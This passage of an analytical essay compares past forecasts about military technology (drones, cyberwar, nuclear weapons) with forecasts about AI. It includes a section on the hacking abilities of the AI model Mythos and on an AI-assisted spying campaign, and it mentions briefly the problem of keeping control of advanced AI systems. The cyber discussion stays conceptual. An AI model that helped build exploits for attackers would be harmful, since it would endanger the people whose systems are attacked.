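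He used three loose categories. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously couldn't attempt. The table below shows the number of verdicts in each category.

| Forecast in 2000 | Number of technologies | Moderate by 2018 | High by 2018 | Revolutionary by 2018 |
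|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

O'Hanlon was right about 19 of the 29 technologies, or 66%. Someone who answered "moderate" every time would have been right about 24, or 83%. All eight of his "high" forecasts were wrong. Seven of those technologies, including biological sensors and nonlethal weapons, advanced more slowly than he expected, and the eighth, robotics, advanced faster.

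But always answering "moderate" would have missed the revolution in computers, which O'Hanlon foresaw. Suppose a forecast gets one penalty point for being one category off and four for being two categories off. O'Hanlon's ten misses were all by one category, so he would get 10 points. The simple rule would get 14, because it would have been two categories off on computer hardware, software and robotics. Which did better therefore depends on how much it matters to catch the few large changes.

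O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, which is generous for the individual forecasts but reasonable for his main claim that most military technology would improve gradually. He also rightly used physics to reject some specific predictions, such as enthusiasts' claim that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. He pointed out that light and radio waves hardly penetrate water and that sonar was already a mature technology. His argument is a reason for caution about the scenario Laird describes, in which AI greatly speeds up research on detecting submarines.

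One of O'Hanlon's largest mistakes was not adequately foreseeing how vulnerable computers would make armed forces to cyberattack. This vulnerability wasn't on the list, but he thinks it may have been the most consequential development of the period. He had examined technologies one at a time, which made it hard to see what they would do together. Drones improved quickly because small computers made them far more capable and because the wars after September 11, 2001 gave American forces an urgent reason to use them.

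The enthusiasts' least accurate predictions were about what victory in battle would achieve. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 but then fought insurgents for years. O'Hanlon notes that no sensor could reliably find enemy fighters at a distance, and that rifles and homemade bombs remained effective. The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons other than a lack of military power.

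### Drones

Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh in the fall of 2020, using drones to destroy many Armenian tanks and air defenses. Commentators called the drones a "magic bullet." A German defense institute concluded that Germany's forces would hardly have stood a chance against an opponent with such drones.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested three earlier predictions about drones against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and rejected them all. The first was that drones would favor attackers, because radar has trouble detecting them. The second was that cheap drones would help weak countries and groups against strong ones. The third was that strikes from a distance would make close combat unnecessary.

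Azerbaijan used some of the same drone models that defenders had shot down in Libya and Syria. The drones did better against Armenia because most Armenian air defense batteries dated from the 1960s and 1970s and had less skilled crews. Azerbaijan also flew old Antonov aircraft by remote control as decoys, and Armenian radars revealed their positions when they switched on to track them. Azerbaijan was also the stronger side, with a defense budget of $2.2 billion in 2020 against Armenia's $638 million. In the most important battle, for the city of Shusha, its special forces fought at close range in fog that kept drones from helping them.

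Some scholars had doubted for years that drones would shift the balance of military power. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown*, published in The Diplomat in 2016, argued that such fears were misplaced. In July 2022, Calcara and colleagues used early evidence from Ukraine in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* to argue that drones were still vulnerable. But their research dealt with large drones that fly for many hours at medium altitude, and small, cheap drones turned out to matter most in Ukraine.

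Ukraine reportedly made and deployed four million drones in 2025. Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units have 20% of its military personnel but cause over 80% of enemy casualties. Per person, that is at least

(80 / 20) ÷ (20 / 80) = 16

times as many as the rest of the force. The comparison flatters the drone crews, since they rely on other soldiers to hold the line and supply them, and the figures describe a former minister's own side. Even so, a weapon that causes most of the casualties in a large war between two conventional armies is no longer marginal. As recently as 2018, O'Hanlon had described the role of drones as important but limited to niche areas.

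The prediction that drones would favor attackers still looks wrong, mainly because drones make it very dangerous to gather troops or move them in the open. *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026) describes minimal territorial gains in 2024 despite the heaviest losses in Europe since the Second World War. The sceptics were therefore right about attack, but partly for the wrong reason, since air defenses were not the main obstacle.

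Calcara and colleagues seem less accurate on whether drones help the weaker side. They warned that drones alone would not make up for inferior conventional forces. Ukraine has also had a great deal of foreign help, but drones have clearly helped it resist a larger army. Iran, far weaker than the United States, launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles in the 2026 war, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. However, Russia also makes drones in huge numbers, so a weak country can expect its stronger enemy to copy whatever works.

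Armies still fight at close range. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who argues that drones have been strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot take or hold territory. Calling them irrelevant overstates the case, since drones can stop the other side from taking territory.

Expert opinion has moved toward the enthusiasts. *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (Pettyjohn, March 2024) concluded that drones had not fundamentally changed war and would not decide who won in Ukraine. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) said that large numbers of cheap drones were making a new style of warfare possible. *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) described the Iran war as clear evidence of the same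 change. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because drones could have transformed how armies fight without determining who wins.

### Whether forecasters keep making the same mistakes

People may foresee a weapon's technical effects better than its political ones. Douhet correctly predicted that bombers could destroy cities but misjudged how civilians would react. Kennedy was right that many countries could build a bomb, but most of them didn't.

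The pattern has important exceptions. The 1937 British casualty estimate, a technical forecast, was more than ten times too high. O'Hanlon's technical forecasts matched the outcome less often than a one-word rule would have. But Jervis was right about the most important political question, whether the superpowers would fight.

Political forecasts about weapons would also fail more often than technical ones even if experts were equally good at both, because a political forecast usually depends on a technical one. If a weapon has an 80% chance of working as expected, and a 50% chance of then having the predicted political effect, the chance of both is only 40%. Forecasters can allow for this by giving the two steps separate probabilities.

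There is better evidence that people underestimate adaptation. Europeans built radar and shelters, and the Soviet Union made its missiles harder to destroy. In Ukraine, soldiers have responded to drones with jamming and netting. The Hoover essay describes even cheaper drones intercepting cheap attack drones. But the people using a new weapon adapt as well. When jamming cut the radio link to their drones, both armies began to control some of them through long fiber-optic cables, which jammers can't affect. Sceptics who correctly expected defenses to catch up with drones still underestimated what drones would do.

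Militaries can also be slow to adapt for reasons unrelated to technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* reports that the entire US military fielded only 16,000 drones in 2026, despite having far more money and four years to watch the war in Ukraine. A forecaster who fully understood the capabilities of drones might still have been wrong about which militaries would have them.

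As with the end of the Cold War, people remember these cases partly because the predictions failed. Correct predictions of gradual change, such as the improvement of jet engines, get less attention. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute lists machine guns, tanks, strategic bombers and other weapons that people expected to make older kinds of military power obsolete, and says that none of them did. The list leaves out predictions that came true, such as the American general Billy Mitchell's argument in the early 1920s that aircraft would make battleships obsolete. By the end of the Second World War, the aircraft carrier had largely replaced them.

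Even research on new weapons is biased toward surprise. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara and colleagues find that most scholars have assumed, without testing, that new technologies favor the attacker. Among these cases, only O'Hanlon's forecasts for 29 technologies are a full list recorded in advance, and they cover one person's judgment of one period. In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) repeated the exercise for 2020 to 2040. He thinks progress in computers, robotics and AI could make these two decades somewhat more revolutionary than the previous two.

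## The dispute over whether cyberwar would transform conflict

Cyber weapons are the closest earlier example of a digital technology that people expected to make existing strategy obsolete. Like AI models, they are software that rivals can't easily count. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether these weapons would transform conflict, and can now compare their predictions with two decades of recorded attacks.

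### From battlefield information to a cyber revolution

Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993), in *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, predicted a kind of war in which "neither mass nor mobility will decide outcomes". Instead, the side that knew more, and could keep its enemy from knowing, would have decisive advantages. They imagined small, light forces compelling large, dug-in armies to surrender with few deaths on either side. They used "cyberwar" to mean disrupting or destroying military information and communication systems, so their forecast was mainly about how armies would fight.

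Twenty years later the argument was mostly about civilian targets. US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", and commentators described how hackers could shut down power grids and airports. Kello (2013) argued in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* that cyber weapons were expanding the range of possible harm between war and peace, and that security scholars were wrong to avoid the subject.

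Kello's policy brief *The Shape of the Cyber Danger* (International Security, 2014) explains why attackers should have the advantage. An attacker needs to understand only the method it chooses, while the defender has to protect a whole network all the time. Malicious code can also sit undiscovered in the defender's computers. The victim may identify the attacker too late to retaliate, which weakens deterrence. Kello concedes that a high-impact attack is expensive but thinks defenders' costs are enormous too.

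Kello worried most about private groups. In 2007 hackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic and disrupted the country's government and banks for several weeks. Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defense clause. Kello concluded that people outside any government could start a crisis between Russia and a nuclear-armed alliance.

### Why damage might gain an attacker little

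Thomas Rid's 2012 article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in arguing that an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. Rid found no cyber attack that met all three conditions, and classified the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Stone, in "Cyber War Will Take Place", replied that force that damages property without killing anyone can still be an act of war. Stone has a point, since bombing an empty factory would surely count. But forecasters don't need to settle the definition, because a blackout does the same harm whether or not it counts as war.

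In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke asks what an attacker would gain from cyberwar. Force can achieve political aims by hurting an enemy until it gives in, or by conquering it. Cyber attacks do neither well, because most of the damage is temporary. If an attack cuts off a country's electricity, the victim has no reason to make concessions once engineers have restored it, since conceding won't recover what was lost. An attacker that wants a lasting gain has to exploit the disruption by other means, usually military force. Gartzke compares cyber attacks to Germany's Stuka dive bombers, which spread panic when ground forces followed but contributed little against Britain, where none did.

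Threats have a different problem. In a simplified version of Gartzke's argument, a government has reason to give in only if

p × H > K,

where p is the chance that the attacker can carry out the threat, H is the harm and K is the cost of giving in. Suppose hackers threaten a blackout that would cost $5 billion, and demand a concession worth $2 billion. If the government sees a 20% chance that they can do it, its expected loss is $1 billion, so it refuses. The hackers could prove their ability by revealing how they got in, but the government would then fix the flaw. The United States faced no such problem with stealth aircraft, since knowing about them didn't help other countries much in stopping them.

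Gartzke concluded that cyber weapons would mainly help countries that were already strong. Lindsay and Kello debated the issue in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014). Kello granted for the sake of argument that code is a poor tool of coercion, but warned that a government could mistake spying for preparation for an attack, or that private hackers could escalate a crisis beyond the government's control. Such accidents are his best reply to Gartzke, whose argument covers only deliberate choices. When sceptics asked where all the catastrophic cyber attacks were, Kello asked where all the nuclear attacks were. Fear of retaliation could explain the absence of both, but catastrophic cyber attacks would also be absent if cyber weapons couldn't do much, so their absence doesn't help much in choosing between the two sides.

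### What Stuxnet required

Both camps cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It manipulated the plant's industrial controllers and damaged hundreds of centrifuges. Kello thought the attack had achieved some of the results of a military strike with less risk of a regional war.

In a 2013 study of the Stuxnet worm, Jon Lindsay concluded that cyber weapons could slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that they were harder to build than most people appreciated. The Bush administration had reportedly authorized $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, not counting the expertise and infrastructure that American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had. The attackers spent years on planning and reconnaissance, even though the Iranians used default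 passwords and left known flaws unpatched. They also designed the worm to make Iran's enrichment plant less efficient rather than wreck it, which Lindsay took as a sign that they feared discovery.

The $300 million is a poor estimate of Stuxnet's cost because it included money for other projects. Natanz was also an unusually hard target. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, a cost-benefit analysis of the operation, finds that the attacker's advantage depends partly on the skill of the organizations involved and is smaller when the target is physical. Erasing data can be much easier than physical sabotage. In 2012 the Shamoon virus disabled tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that precise physical sabotage was difficult, but we can infer little from it about what other attacks cost.

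### Counting attacks between rival states

Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, collected public reports of cyber attacks between states that were already rivals. They found 110 incidents, and only 20 of 126 active rivalries had any cyber conflict. The Duck of Minerva blog post *Cyber Spillover*, which uses the same data, connects only three of the 110 incidents to further international tensions.

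By 2022 the researchers had expanded the dataset to 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruptions and about 11% did more serious damage. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means mass deaths, no incident scored above 6.

Only 2.8% of the incidents produced a concession, down from 4.5% of the 266 incidents in the previous version of the dataset. Both percentages come to about 12 incidents, so the 167 added cases included practically no new concessions.

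*How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) acknowledges that the count has gaps. It can't include attacks that nobody noticed, but those are more likely to be spying than blackouts, so adding them would probably make the record look even less like war. The focus on states is a more serious problem, because Kello's argument depends heavily on private groups. A reviewer in an H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) roundtable objected that studying pairs of rival states misses much of what shapes cyber conflict. The severity scale also reserves its top score for deaths and may understate economic harm. NotPetya, Russian malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

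Twenty-one years of data also can't rule out a rare disaster. If catastrophic attacks came at random once every seven years on average, the chance of seeing none from 2000 to 2020 would be e^(−21/7), or 5%. If they came once every twenty years, that chance would be 35%. The sceptics have good evidence about ordinary cyber conflict, but the worst case is much less certain, as it is with wars.

### Cyber attacks during the wars in Ukraine

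Gartzke expected cyber attacks to be most useful alongside military force, and Ukraine has provided two tests. In "Invisible Digital Front" (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of about 1,800 cyber attacks with that of about 26,000 military operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. The cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and the hackers struggled to respond to battlefield events. Data from Syria gave similar results. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours.

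Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the argument that it had been saving its best cyber weapons for a larger war. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Russia followed this temporary interruption with a ground attack, the combination Gartzke had described, but failed to take Kyiv. In a December 2022 assessment for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman judged that cyber attacks might have helped the initial invasion modestly but had done negligible damage to Ukrainian targets since.

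Ukraine's strong defence is part of the explanation. It had dealt with Russian hackers for eight years, and Western technology companies helped it. A less prepared country might have suffered more. Even so, Russia had skilled hackers, a large army and strong reasons to use both, so the war is probably the best evidence the sceptics have.

The same war better supports Arquilla and Ronfeldt's original idea. Drones and satellites have made it much easier to find and hit enemy forces, although large numbers of troops and weapons still matter when losses are so heavy. How accurate their forecast looks depends on whether "cyberwar" means hacking or knowing more than the enemy.

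### Steady competition below war

In a 2022 book that is the main statement of cyber persistence theory, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that both camps were looking for war and missed what states actually do. They start from the fact that computer networks keep rivals in constant contact. Because software always has flaws, a state can keep making small gains without threatening anyone or starting a war. Deterrence does little to prevent this, so a state protects itself by continually finding and fixing its own weaknesses and exploiting those of its rivals.

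US Cyber Command adopted a similar strategy. A critical Cato Institute paper quotes the command's definition of persistence, which begins with "the continuous ability to anticipate the adversary's vulnerabilities".

The theory fits the large share of espionage in the incident data. It also fits the scarcity of concessions, since spies and thieves rarely ask for any. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. The theft didn't involve coercing a government. It also shows that cyber tools can help a poor country, which supports the middle position that Perkovich and Levite take in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*. They see these tools as a complement to powerful states' other capabilities, and as a possible way for weaker actors to balance a stronger opponent.

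It is harder to show that many small gains add up to a shift in power. China stole American trade secrets while its economy was catching up, but it was also investing heavily and expanding its trade. To test the theory, researchers would have to separate the effect of theft from that of other factors, and the theory's supporters would have to say beforehand how large an effect they expect.

### The argument after Mythos

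Most of this evidence predates AI models that can do skilled hacking. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could secure their software, but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on those abilities and distinguished finding a software flaw from building an exploit, a working method of using that flaw.

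Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, on an index that mostly measured exploit building. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software.

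Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement in AI performance on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every attempt. But according to a news report by Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

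These advances weaken Lindsay's argument the most. He inferred from Stuxnet that serious attacks need the resources of a strong state, but a model that can do an expert's work reduces the resources needed. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so small groups may soon have abilities that only governments had in 2010. They would still lack some of what Stuxnet required, such as detailed knowledge of one secret plant.

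AI could also weaken Gartzke's argument about threats. Suppose an attacker demonstrates its ability, and the defender then has a 90% chance of finding and fixing any other flaw the attacker holds. With n such flaws, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The chance that the defender misses at least one flaw is 10% with one flaw and 88% with twenty. An attacker that can easily find more flaws can therefore risk revealing some of them. The formula overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that the defender finds each flaw independently. A defender with the same AI might find most of them at once.

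AI could also give hackers more time to attack before software is patched. When a company releases a fix, hackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. If customers install the fix within 20 days, an exploit that takes 30 days to build comes too late. If AI cuts the building time to one day, hackers have 19 days to attack. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models capable of this would force defenders to patch much faster.

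Gartzke's argument about temporary damage holds up better. Even if blackouts become easier to cause, engineers can still repair them. The argument would fail only if attackers could break in again faster than defenders recovered, so that the damage lasted. One early case looks more like what persistence theory describes than like cyberwar. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations, and had succeeded against a few.

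The sceptics' forecast that hacking alone would rarely win wars or force concessions therefore remains reasonable, but their view of who can carry out a serious attack probably needs revising. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls these abilities a national security risk requiring urgent action. The two positions are compatible, because an attack on hospitals could be a disaster even if no government gained anything by it.

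### How far the precedent applies to AI

Predictions about cyberwar often went wrong by inferring what a government would do from what an attacker could do, and forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same way. A forecaster who hears that AI will let a country disable its rival's power grid should still ask what that country would gain and whether it could keep the gain. Familiar ideas about coercion were enough to raise these questions in 2013, and they led to better forecasts than the claim that cyber weapons had made old strategy obsolete. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that AI has no precedent.

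Lindsay's 2013 estimate of how hard hacking was may have been right at the time, but by 2026 it had begun to look dated. Sceptical forecasts about AI have the same weakness if they rest on the limits or cost of present systems.

The comparison between cyber weapons and AI fails where AI could make a country stronger. Hacking can damage a rival or steal from it, but nobody expected cyber weapons to speed up scientific research or double the size of an economy. Gartzke argued that cyber damage matters politically mainly when it changes the later balance of power, and doubted that it usually would. AI that greatly raised growth would change that balance without damaging anything. A country could also reveal its larger economy without losing it, whereas a hacker who reveals a software flaw may no longer be able to use it. Gartzke's reasons for doubting a cyber revolution are therefore good reasons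 to doubt some forecasts about AI as a weapon, but they have little bearing on forecasts based on growth.

Hacking could still shorten a country's lead in AI by letting spies steal a leading model. If AI becomes as valuable as the growth forecasts suggest, that theft could be worth far more than causing any blackout.

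## Historical analogies in decisions, from archives and experiments

Comparing AI with cyber weapons, or with any earlier technology, is reasoning by analogy. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), the best-known study of the subject, defines a historical analogy as an inference that if two events separated in time agree in one respect, they may also agree in another. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) quotes former US Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, who called historical reasoning the "dominant mental methodology of real policymakers". If Carter was right, the comparisons officials make may affect AI policy more than any IR theory does.

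### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Khong lists six "diagnostic tasks" that an analogy helps a leader perform: defining the situation, judging the stakes, finding a possible response, estimating that response's chance of success, deciding whether it is morally right, and seeing its dangers.

His main case is President Lyndon Johnson's decision in 1965 to send large numbers of American troops to fight in South Vietnam. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared hesitation to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, and wanted to cut American losses. Others thought of Korea, where American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion.

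Munich was a reason to fight but offered little guidance on how to do so, while Korea offered more. In 1950 American forces advanced toward the Chinese border, and China sent in a huge army. When a general assured Johnson in July 1965 that China would stay out of Vietnam, Johnson replied that General MacArthur hadn't expected the Chinese in Korea either. Khong argues that this memory explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war rather than withdrawal or an all-out attack.

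Officials did examine these comparisons, at least on paper. Ball and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, each criticized the analogy that weakened the case for his own policy. In a memo of October 1964, Ball pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government, a United Nations mandate and an enemy that invaded openly across a border, while South Vietnam had none of these. Bundy wrote a memo in June 1965 explaining why the United States was not in France's position.

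### Whether the analogies caused the decision

That pattern supports the sceptics, who think leaders choose a policy first and find a precedent for it later. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* notes that political actors also invoke historical lessons to sell policies they favor for other reasons.

Archives allow a partial test of whether officials use analogies only to sell policies. If so, analogies should appear in speeches but not in private discussions. Khong found them throughout the private record. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because officials also try to persuade people in private meetings, as Lodge did with the president.

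Johnson's remark about MacArthur is better evidence, since it raised a difficulty for a course he was inclined to take. Some of the officials also drew their analogies from experience long before 1965, so they could hardly have invented them to suit the occasion. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began, and Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government during its war in Indochina.

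But no document can show what Johnson would have done if he had never heard of Korea. Domestic politics could explain the same choice. Withdrawal would have exposed him to the charge of losing a country to communism, and a full mobilization would have threatened his social programs in Congress. A limited war avoided both, at least for a while.

### What experiments have found

Experimenters can change the analogy and hold everything else constant, which historians can't do. In Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 42 political science undergraduates recommended an American response to an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbor. Some read a version that hinted at the Second World War, in which refugees fled in boxcars, the expected invasion was a "Blitzkrieg", and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another version,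 the refugees used small boats, the invasion was a "Quickstrike", and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, a reminder of Vietnam. None of these details were relevant to what the United States should do. Yet students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention, even though they did not rate the crisis as any more similar to the Second World War.

Two companion studies found a similar effect among 14 sportswriters and 18 college coaches, who rated imaginary football players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

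These samples are tiny. Even if Gilovich had split the 42 students into just two equal groups, their average answers would have had to differ by more than 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Since only large differences reach significance in an experiment that small, those that do will often overstate the true effect.

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four larger experiments about real events. In the first two, with 132 Belgian students and 392 British adults, people read that the Second World War had resulted either from harshness toward Germany at Versailles in 1919 or from softness at Munich. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in its nuclear talks with Iran, and estimated what Iran would do. On average, the historical lessons did not carry over to these estimates, and reading about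 Munich did not make people more pessimistic about a conciliatory policy. The lessons did have some influence on people who knew little about current affairs.

In their third experiment, Ghilani and colleagues told 361 people either that American strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of September 11, 2001 or that the strikes had prevented something worse. They report that people told the strikes had provoked the attacks expected less from Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State. After adjusting for people's earlier views, this group's average score was −9.6 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with −5.3 for the other group. But the paper's unadjusted averages show the opposite, at −4.9 and −13.1 respectively. Someone may have swapped the labels, but until that is clear the result deserves little weight. The fourth experiment, which compared Catalonia with Kosovo,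 found no effect.

Across all 1,282 participants, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people with below-average knowledge, it was about 0.24. A study of this size would detect a true effect of 0.08 only about 30% of the time, so the experiments can't rule out a small effect across all participants. They make a large one unlikely, at least when people read a single text about a distant event. A president who lived through the event may react very differently.

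In three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, Blair and colleagues found that when an imaginary president justified a policy with a historical analogy, the share of people who thought it was the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Analogies worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. Because analogies help win support, leaders have a motive to cite history whether or not it guided them, so their public speeches are poor evidence of how they decided.

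### Vivid events and a way to check them

Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) why leaders so often draw on the wrong precedent. People learn most from events they lived through, especially early in adult life, and from events that mattered greatly to their country. They remember what happened better than why it happened, so if a firm policy preceded a success, they conclude that firmness works, even if the success had another cause. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) points out that people rely on both a formative event and the most recent comparable one, which is a very small sample.

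Munich is the standard example of a historical analogy in foreign policy. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, lists Harry Truman in Korea, Anthony Eden in the Suez crisis and John F. Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis among the leaders who invoked its lessons. South Korea survived after three years of war, Britain had to withdraw from Egypt in humiliation, and the missile crisis ended in a bargain. A forecaster who knew only that each leader had Munich in mind could not have predicted these outcomes.

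The historian Ernest May, in a 1973 book on the "lessons" of the past, found that policymakers tend to seize on the first analogy that comes to mind and do not test it. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt advised officials to first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are only presuming, and then list how each analogy resembles the present and how it differs. They also advised officials to ask what new facts would change their minds, which pushes them toward forecasts that can later be scored.

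### The nuclear analogy for AI

The table applies the method to the most common analogy for advanced AI.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Aircraft collected fallout from the first Soviet test; satellites can count missile silos | Large data centers are visible, but the abilities of the models inside them are not | Partial |
| Civilian use | Power stations and medicine, mostly separate from bombs | The same model can write business software and find ways to attack it | Poor |
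| Private ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies build and own the leading models | Poor |
| Copying | Each bomb needs uranium or plutonium from large plants | Anyone who has a model's files can copy them at once, but running many copies takes many chips | Poor for models, better for chips |
| Testing | An explosion proves that the design works | Tests are imprecise, and developers may discover an ability months later | Poor |
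| Destructiveness | One bomb can destroy a city in seconds | Depends on what people connect the system to, and on whether they keep control of it | Unknown |

A forecast may depend on only one row, so counting the "poor" entries would be a mistake. Copying matters most when forecasting whether export controls can slow a rival, and the analogy is fairly useful there because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, physical and hard to make. The analogy is much weaker for a treaty that limits what models can do, where observability matters most.

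Even the clearest historical analogy needs to be applied with care. A Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence and deterrence notes that some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, even after aircraft had collected radioactive samples from the test, and wanted more intelligence first. The first superintelligence will leave no such physical sample to collect, and the essay predicts that governments will recognize it only gradually. Officials will presumably argue much longer over evidence such as a benchmark score than they did over the radioactive samples.

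A nuclear weapon has no goals, so controlling it means controlling the people around it. Developers of advanced AI also have to control the system itself, and Cold War strategists left no theory of how to do this.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The comparison performs most of Khong's tasks. It defines the situation as a race against a dangerous enemy, puts national survival at stake, prescribes a government crash program and implies that the program will succeed.

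Like the Manhattan Project, a government program to build AGI would need enormous plants, a great deal of electricity and a small number of exceptional scientists. But the Manhattan Project was secret, and announcing an AGI program in a public report alerts China to it. The atomic bomb also had no commercial market, while American companies are already spending heavily to build AGI because they expect to sell it. A government program might therefore add less than its supporters hope.

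The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would build one first, but Allied investigators concluded in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere close. If China is not racing toward superintelligence, which is disputed, an American crash program could repeat the mistake and this time create the competitor it was meant to beat. Supporters of such a program can fairly answer that nobody in 1942 knew how far behind Germany was, so building the bomb was a sensible precaution. However, that answer addresses only the danger of coming second, not the danger that either side loses control of what it builds.

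### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected a Manhattan Project for AI, partly because they expected rivals to try to stop it. They instead adapted mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate Jervis described, in which each side can retaliate even after being attacked. Under their AI version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", any government that bids for dominance through superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* says this already roughly describes the great powers' situation, and urges governments to make it more stable by, for example, building data centers away from cities and spelling out how they would escalate.

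A simple calculation shows how much the two kinds of deterrence differ. Suppose a government would gain G from a successful bid and lose L if its rival punished or sabotaged the bid, in which case it gains nothing. Let q be the chance that the rival does so successfully. The threat deters if

q × L > (1 − q) × G, or q > G / (G + L).

With nuclear retaliation, the loss L is vast. If the gain G is 100 and L is 10,000, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Sabotage may only destroy a data center and set the project back some months. If L is 10, the chance of successful sabotage, q, has to exceed about 91%. To succeed, the rival must notice the project in time, decide to attack and then do enough damage. If each of these steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, q is only 51%.

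Critics have focused on these steps. In "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubted that governments could tell when a rival was getting close to superintelligence. A government might fail to notice, or attack a harmless project by mistake. The threat to bomb data centers is also less credible if their owner has nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025), and the proposal is easier to defend than the calculation implies. A nuclear threat that fails to deter has failed completely, but if a threat of sabotage fails, the sabotage itself can still stop the project, and rivals can repeat it. Gartzke's objection that cyber damage is temporary has less force here, since a saboteur may only want time to catch up or negotiate. The risk of a wider war raises L, but it also makes the rival more reluctant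 to attack. The proposal is therefore more plausible as a way to delay a rival than as a source of the lasting caution that nuclear weapons produced.

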